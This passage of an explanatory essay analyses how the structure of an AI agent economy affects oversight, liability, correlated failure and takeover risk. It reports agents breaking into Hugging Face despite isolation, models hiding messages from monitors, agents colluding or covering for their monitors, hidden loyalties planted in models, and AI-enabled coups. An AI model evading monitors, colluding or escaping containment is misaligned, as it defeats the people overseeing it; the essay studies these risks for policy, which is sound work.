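Agents are also harder to test and stop in a fragmented economy. Twenty orchestrators, 500 screening agents and five models could combine in 50,000 ways, and a fault might appear in only some of them. A regulator could ban one screening agent, but a similar one might be on sale the same day. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so controls work only at the remaining chokepoints.

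One advantage of fragmentation for oversight is that independent companies can catch each other's failures. Outsiders contained the Hugging Face break-in before OpenAI noticed what its agent was doing. If one company had owned both the agent and the system it attacked, that company might have kept the incident secret.

### Oversight in a layered economy

In a layered outcome, an overseer could test a few models thoroughly and order their makers to withdraw them. But a specialist can still turn a safe model into a harmful agent through the instructions, tools and data it adds. Withdrawing a model to stop one bad specialist would also stop every other agent that runs on it. Because these agents share a model, one fault in it could make thousands of them fail at once.

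Orchestrators can act more precisely, by refusing to send work to a single specialist, and they see more of the traffic between companies than anyone else. But an orchestrator that competes with its specialists also has a reason to remove good ones, and a specialist it drops may have nowhere to appeal.

Competition among model makers would make the withdrawal of a model less disruptive. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, and a tool that offered several companies' models could have moved its customers to another one. A company that had built its agents around Fable alone did not have that option, even if it bought access through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

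| Task | Consolidated | Fragmented | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Full records, but the firm decides what to reveal | Records scattered among many firms | Orchestrators see much of the traffic |
| Tracing | Usually leads to one firm | Fails if any firm lacks records | Easy for the model, harder for the specialist |
| Testing | Few systems to test | Too many combinations to test | Models are easy to test, finished agents are not |
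| Stopping | Fast, but every user pays | Slow, and replacements are easy to find | Fast for models, but hits many agents |

### Registration, licences and logs

Tracing would be easier if every agent had a registered identity. Hadfield and Koh point out that human identity is partly a legal invention. China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames to collect taxes, and companies have to register with an American state before they can sue in its courts. A shop can use a directory like the one in Visa's protocol to identify which agent is calling, but the directory doesn't settle who is liable for what the agent does.

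One option is to require a registered person or company to answer for everything an agent does. Hadfield and Koh note that this conflicts with existing law, which rarely holds people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent. A person who appoints a human agent is normally liable only for acts within the authority the agent had or appeared to have. The limits of that authority are fairly clear if the agent is told to shortlist five applicants, but an instruction to make a million dollars could seem to authorise almost anything.

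Another option is to make the agent a legal person, as a corporation is, with assets that a court can seize. Suppose an agent has assets of $10,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $10,000, but the agent can pay at most $10,000 if the accident happens, so its expected payment is $100. An owner who had nothing else at stake would not spend $200 to prevent the accident. Compulsory insurance would correct this, but insurers might charge an unknown start-up more than a large firm with years of claims data.

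A register could also record each agent's past behaviour. Hadfield and Koh warn that longer records are not always better, because buyers may crowd towards a few agents with long and favourable histories. Erasing old entries would give newcomers a better chance but would also help agents with bad histories. Agents might falsify their records, and an owner could retire an agent with a bad record and register a new one.

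Hadfield and Koh also suggest that agents working in law, finance or critical infrastructure may need special training and something like an occupational licence. An examiner would test the finished agent, because testing the underlying model isn't enough. But the licence would reflect only the version that the examiner tested. If each examination cost $50,000 and a firm updated its agent every month, retesting would cost $600,000 a year. Retesting only after major changes would be cheaper, but someone would have to decide which changes count as major.

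They also suggest approved protocols that allow monitoring. MCP and A2A already carry requests and results between companies, so a common log format could record who asked whom for what, and when. In the hiring example, the log would show that the orchestrator chose the screening firm, along with what the orchestrator sent. It wouldn't show the reason for the rejection, because A2A lets an agent keep its memory and tools private.

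Besides costing money to store, the logs would contain applicants' personal details and reveal who does business with whom. If the orchestrator kept them for everyone, it would hold the evidence in disputes about its own conduct. Instead, each company could keep its own copy and send an independent registry only a fingerprint, a short code computed from the record. Anyone given the record could later check that it had not changed, and the registry would never see its contents.

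Rules are easier to enforce on large developers because there are few of them. According to AAIF, a European code of practice covers documentation and copyright for all makers of general-purpose models, and safety and security for makers of the most capable models. Conner cites two US bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at a legal framework. He wants any government power to restrict a model to come with compulsory disclosure and court review. Such rules could improve testing and set deadlines for reporting incidents, but they would not have made the screening firm check how its agent treated career gaps.

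### Do the rules favour large firms?

Critics object that oversight could push the agent economy towards consolidation. letsgetspatial recalls in *Fable 5 and the Friday Night Shutdown* that Sacks had warned eight months earlier that Anthropic's talk about safety could lead to rules that favoured established companies. If compliance costs $2 million a year whatever a firm's size, it takes 20% of revenue at a firm with $10 million in sales but only 0.02% at one with $10 billion.

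Rules can also increase vertical integration, even if they don't drive any firm out of business. In the earlier example, after agents had halved transaction costs, a company could buy some work for 95 or do it in-house for 105. Suppose that agreements, shared records and outside audits add 12 to the cost of buying, while internal records add 1 to the cost of doing the work in-house. Buying now costs 107 and doing it in-house costs 106, so the company does the work itself. Article 25's written agreements could have this effect because they add work to dealings between companies.

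But rules can also make it cheaper to buy from unfamiliar suppliers. Suppose 100 employers each check the same 50 screening agents, at $1,000 per check. Together they spend $5 million. If a licensing body examined each agent once for $20,000, the total would be $1 million. Hydari and Muzaffar note that certification and warranties can also make responsibility easier to transfer, which their theory requires before a firm can safely outsource work.

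But the screening firms would pay the $20,000, and small ones might not be able to afford it. Lawmakers could scale the fee to revenue or exempt small developers. An exemption helps less if large customers demand the same paperwork anyway to protect themselves.

Small firms can fare worse without published rules. In June, Anthropic worked with officials for two weeks and trained a new filter to get its model back, which few start-ups could have done. Just Security describes the June executive order as part of a style of regulation that relies on executive discretion and alliances with private companies. Large companies can build those alliances more easily.

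How oversight affects market structure depends heavily on how often a firm has to prove the same thing. Specialists benefit from a licence that every buyer accepts, but having to negotiate separately with each buyer favours large integrated firms. Article 25 of the AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, allows the Commission's AI Office to recommend model contract terms. If companies used them, a specialist could prepare one set of documents for all its customers.

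## What each outcome means for risk

Poor oversight does the most damage when one actor becomes too powerful to stop, or when harm spreads through many systems before anyone understands it. Unipolar risk is the danger that one system, or the people who control it, will gain decisive power. Distributed risk is the danger that many systems will cause harm by interacting, with none of them dominant or clearly responsible. A consolidated agent economy can also carry distributed risk, and a fragmented one can also carry unipolar risk, partly because thousands of independent firms can run their agents on the same model.

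### One actor in control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency could be a world government, a dictator or an AI system, and it could rule well or badly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argues that the first project to build an AI far more capable than people might be able to create a singleton. If the AI could improve itself, its lead might grow too quickly for anyone to catch up. The AI or its owners could then prevent rivals from appearing. Any mistake in the AI's goals might be permanent, because nobody would have the power to correct it.

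People could also use obedient AI to take power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone trying to seize a country has needed help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.004%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only 50 people, the chance rises to 61%.

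Davidson and co-authors describe several routes to such a coup. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader, or a small group could keep the strongest hacking and military planning capabilities to itself. Both would be easier in a consolidated agent economy, where one company's leaders might direct millions of agents and decide who else could use the best ones.

Somebody could also train a hidden loyalty into a model that other organisations then adopt, even if the economy doesn't consolidate. If three companies supplied the models for a layered economy, an insider who did this at one of them could reach every bank, ministry and newspaper whose agents ran on that company's model.

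A large company would still need capabilities that others couldn't match, and governments have courts, police and armies. The US government got Anthropic to suspend two of its best models within hours. But that power would be dangerous in the hands of officials planning a coup.

### Harm from many systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, as when two cars swerve to the same side to avoid each other. Agents with different goals can come into conflict, even if each does exactly what its user asked. Agents that ought to compete, such as those of rival sellers, can collude.

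A group can fail even when each member seems to work well alone. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and asked it factual questions after each rewrite. It answered about 96% correctly at first but under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Newer models would probably lose less information, but small losses still add up over many handovers, as in Williamson's hierarchies.

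Attacks can spread through a network too. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one doctored image led an agent to pass harmful instructions to others in a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only logarithmically with its size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, for example, 20 steps would reach a million.

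In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) add that a dangerous level of ability could be spread across a network of agents. In what they call patchwork AGI, individually limited agents would together match the full range of human abilities by passing each task to the agent best at it. A better orchestrator could bring this about suddenly, and developers might not notice because they mostly test systems one at a time. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the same gap between checking each agent and assuring the whole system.

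Patchwork AGI matters most if a network can do things that the best single model cannot. Experiments with teams of agents have found such gains on some tasks, but often one agent did as well. Tomašev and colleagues argue that networks will form anyway, because a cheap specialist is good enough for most jobs. That is a good reason to expect networks, but a network formed to save money may not be more capable than the best model. We would need to test the network as a whole to find out.

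*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any attack or sudden jump in AI ability. Employers pay wages because they need workers, and governments listen to citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces people in these roles, employers and governments have less reason to serve them. Each replacement may make sense to the company or agency that makes it, and those that hold back may lose to competitors.

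This argument's weak point is that people would still have votes and property. If citizens owned the companies, they could live on the profits. Kulveit and colleagues reply that wealth and political power influence each other, so losing one would weaken people's hold on the other. An economic model gives another reason ownership might not be enough.

### Machines that copy themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which consumers own all the firms and all the electricity. Each firm runs one machine, whose software determines how much of the machine's output goes into copies of the machine and how much into goods for consumers. A machine lasts for one round of production, and its copies inherit its software. Firms can cut a machine's electricity but cannot change its software.

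Suppose each machine produces 1.5 units of output. It must make one replacement to keep the economy going, which leaves 0.5 units of goods for people. Now suppose an error produces a few machines that each make 1.01 copies of themselves and only 0.49 units of goods. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty ones sell at the same price and receive the same electricity. After 100 rounds, there are 2.7 times as many faulty machines, while the number of other machines hasn't changed.

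If buyers could see exactly how each AI system would behave, they would pay nothing for the faulty ones. A firm with a faulty system could not sell more copies of it and would cut the system's electricity, so the fault would not spread. Competition would then keep AI systems working for people.

Ely and Szentes prove that this protection disappears once the buyers' information is even slightly imperfect. Suppose buyers measure how many copies a machine made with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction, and errors become steadily rarer towards that limit. A normal machine makes one copy, so its reading can fall anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gives a reading above 1.1 only 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers then scrap everything it made, it leaves 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005 copies on average, so the fault spreads. A machine that makes 1.05 copies is caught 12.5% of the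 time and leaves only 0.92 on average, so that fault dies out.

The market therefore stops large faults but not small ones. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines, and people consume nothing. Electricity is free by then, so no firm loses money by running the machines. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI turns all the world's resources into paperclips. Here, competition among ordinary firms leads to a similar outcome without a dominant system.

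Better measurement does slow the spread of faults. If the largest error in the example fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the fastest-spreading fault would take nearly 14,000 rounds to double instead of about 140. The theorem describes where the economy ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. It also depends on large errors being very rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5% chance of catching the machine that makes 1.01 copies, and it would die out if they scrapped everything it made whenever they caught it.

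The model leaves out much of what people could do. A company can reinstall an approved version of its software and use a digital fingerprint to check that a copy hasn't changed. This would stop simple copying errors, but Ely and Szentes also have in mind AI that helps train new AI, and a fingerprint can't show whether the new system has picked up a different goal. People also choose which systems to build, though they can only select for qualities they can see.

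Consolidation might help here. A small firm has no reason to worry about its effect on the whole economy, but a single owner would see the supply of goods falling and could scrap the entire stock of machines. This assumes the owner still had a good version of the machines to start again from and wanted to produce goods for other people.

### Many firms on one model

Agents that share a model or supplier can also fail together, which is called correlated failure. Suppose ten firms each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. Their failures could have separate causes or all come from one fault in a shared model.

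| | Separate causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms that fail | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

The average number of failures is the same with or without a shared model, so a firm that looks only at its own risk has no reason to avoid sharing one. Its customers do, because they can switch to the other nine firms if one fails, but not if all ten fail together. Partial independence doesn't help much. If only a tenth of each firm's risk came from the shared model, the chance that all ten failed together would still be about 0.1%.

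Ten firms that use the same model can carry both kinds of risk. Whoever controls the model, or breaks into it, could influence all ten. If an accidental fault in the model causes harm at all ten firms, each is responsible for only a small part of it.

Using models from different companies reduces the risk of shared mistakes less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Firms that each choose the best model available may therefore end up with systems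 that make similar mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated hiring by up to 20 firms that each interviewed a quarter of the applicants. If all 20 firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% received none. Some of them may have been weak candidates whom every firm should have rejected. But a good applicant whom one model misjudges would also have fewer second chances than the number of employers suggests.

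Taking the majority answer from several models isn't a reliable solution. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote couldn't show which one.

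Some of this agreement comes from bad tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and attributed this to flaws in the test. Multiple-choice questions are also only a rough guide to how agents fail at real work. The results are still evidence against treating ten suppliers as ten independent safeguards.

### Can competing systems check each other?

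People who favour fragmentation often argue that many competing systems will restrain one another. This works only if the systems make different mistakes, see enough of each other's work, and gain something by reporting a problem.

Suppose an agent gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a second model that checks its work would get 50 of those 100 wrong too. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 50, 30 errors pass the check. If their wrong answers were unrelated, about 17 would. Kim, Garg and colleagues found a related bias in models used as judges, which overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

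Competitors may also do better by cooperating at everyone else's expense. Suppose two petrol stations use programs that learn from experience which prices earn the most. When one cuts its price, the other soon matches it, so the cut wins few customers, and both programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating. German petrol stations began to use pricing algorithms widely in 2017. According to Hammond and colleagues, adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with competition.

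One possible reason is that such programs experiment too little to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Hadfield and Koh cite research in which forcing the programs to experiment more pushed prices back towards the competitive level. They also warn that one supplier could sell many rival firms agents that are good at keeping prices high. These firms might never discuss prices with each other.

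Agents could also collude against the people or systems that monitor them. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, researchers asked one model to hide a message in ordinary-looking text for another model to decode. GPT-4 got its messages past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time. Success rose when the sender and receiver shared knowledge that the monitor lacked. The experiment shows that these models can collude when asked, but not that they tend to.

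Agents that run on the same model may cooperate especially easily. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the copy to make the same choice, and should therefore cooperate. This could prevent pointless conflict between two companies' agents, but it could also help an agent and its monitor cover for each other.

Competition is a better safeguard when a rival suffers from the harm and can see it happening. A company whose systems are under attack has a strong reason to stop the agent responsible, but two companies that both profit from high prices, or from skipping the same safety test, have no such reason to intervene.

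### Is one careful developer safer?

Some argue that one careful developer would be safer than many competing ones. If each developer has a 1% chance per year of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one of ten independent developers does so is 9.6%. Having fewer developers is therefore safer if a single release could cause a worldwide disaster. But if others can contain the damage, ten developers may be safer than one, because the other nine can keep essential services running and help with the response. Much of the disagreement about consolidation is about whether people could contain the first serious failure.

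Competition can also make each developer's agents riskier. Suppose an agent costs $1.10 per job with thorough safety checks and $1.00 without them, but skipping them causes an average of 30 cents of damage per job. Buyers who bear the damage will pay for the safer agent if they can tell which one it is. If they can't, they will buy the cheaper one, and careful suppliers will lose sales.

Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates so that careful suppliers can charge more. But buyers may knowingly choose a cheap, unsafe agent if the damage falls on somebody else. For that case, they suggest charging agents for the harm they cause to others, though they admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

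A single developer would not have to cut corners to keep up with rivals. But it would have to be careful and stay careful under new leaders, and outsiders would need some way to check. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about a break-in it already knew about. A company with no competitors would have even less to fear from a delay like that.

Someone would also have to stop everyone else from building similar systems, and a company or government with enough power to do this would already be close to Bostrom's singleton. The argument for one careful developer is therefore stronger for a public body with limited powers and outside inspectors than for a private company that happens to be ahead.

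### Firms and goals

An agent's behaviour depends on its training as well as its owner's instructions, so we can't tell how many separate sets of goals are at work by counting firms.

| | Shared goals | Separate goals |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | Copies of one agent that all pursue the chief executive's aims | A sales agent rewarded for new customers and a credit agent rewarded for avoiding bad debts |
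| Many firms | Rival banks' agents whose common model has a hidden loyalty | Rival banks' agents that each serve only their own bank |

Instructions usually cover ordinary cases, and training matters more in situations that nobody foresaw. If 1,000 competing firms used agents built on the same model, those agents could behave differently day to day and still act alike in a crisis. Tomašev and colleagues expect copies of one model to have fewer conflicting goals, which makes them easier to coordinate, but a mistake in their shared goals would affect them all.

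A group can also behave as if it had a goal that none of its members started with. The agents that broke into Hugging Face during the July 2026 tests are an example. They came from one source, but agents from different companies could also influence one another if they could communicate.

Regulators could test whether agents from different firms act independently by putting them in the same unfamiliar situation and giving them a chance to help each other avoid a monitor. If the agents reacted alike, there would effectively be fewer independent actors than firms.

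### Insulated markets for agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should trade in controlled markets, separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Every agent would have an identity linked to a legal owner. Some would have to put down a deposit before taking on risky work and would lose it if they acted maliciously or carelessly. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if, for example, the number of transactions suddenly jumped. People would approve important actions before they affected the outside world.

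The flash crash of 2010 is one reason for these limits. It wiped out about $1 trillion of value in around 15 minutes, and trading algorithms probably made it worse. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues warn that a similar crash among agents could spill over into the wider economy. A separate currency for agents might help to contain it. But they accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents create value through their connections to the outside world, which can also spread harm.

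Human approval would become a bottleneck. If a market produced a million outside actions a day and each took two minutes to review, it would need more than 4,000 people working eight-hour days. Reviewing only the riskiest 1% would take about 42 people, but somebody would have to identify that 1%, and agents might learn to make dangerous actions look routine. Tomašev and colleagues want to keep some of the monitoring thresholds secret for this reason. That secrecy might also make it hard for an honest specialist to learn why it lost access.

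They don't expect any single safeguard to be enough, so their plan combines market rules, minimum standards for each agent, active monitoring and outside regulation. If each of these four layers missed one attack in ten, and their failures were unrelated, only one attack in 10,000 would get through. If all four relied on AI checkers with the same blind spot, as many as one in ten could get through. The plan would therefore be much stronger if some checks used ordinary software or people, and if the AI checkers had different weaknesses.

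Deposits, reviews and gateways would add to the cost of buying from outside specialists, as would the AI Act's written agreements. The added cost could push work into the largest firms, where the market's safeguards wouldn't apply. Regulators could avoid this by applying the same safeguards inside companies that run very large numbers of agents.

Companies would also be reluctant to join first, because their competitors could keep using agents on the open internet with fewer restrictions. Agents already shop, write software and send payments outside any such market. Isolation is also hard to achieve, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with narrow uses that are easier to control. Automated trading between financial firms might be a good candidate, because exchanges already identify their members and can halt trading.

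Whoever ran the market's identity system and emergency controls would also gain a great deal of power. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture these systems and turn them against everyone else. They propose limiting the computing power any one group of agents can accumulate and having several independent overseers. Spreading the controls among different bodies would make them harder to capture, but it would slow the response to a crisis that might last only minutes.
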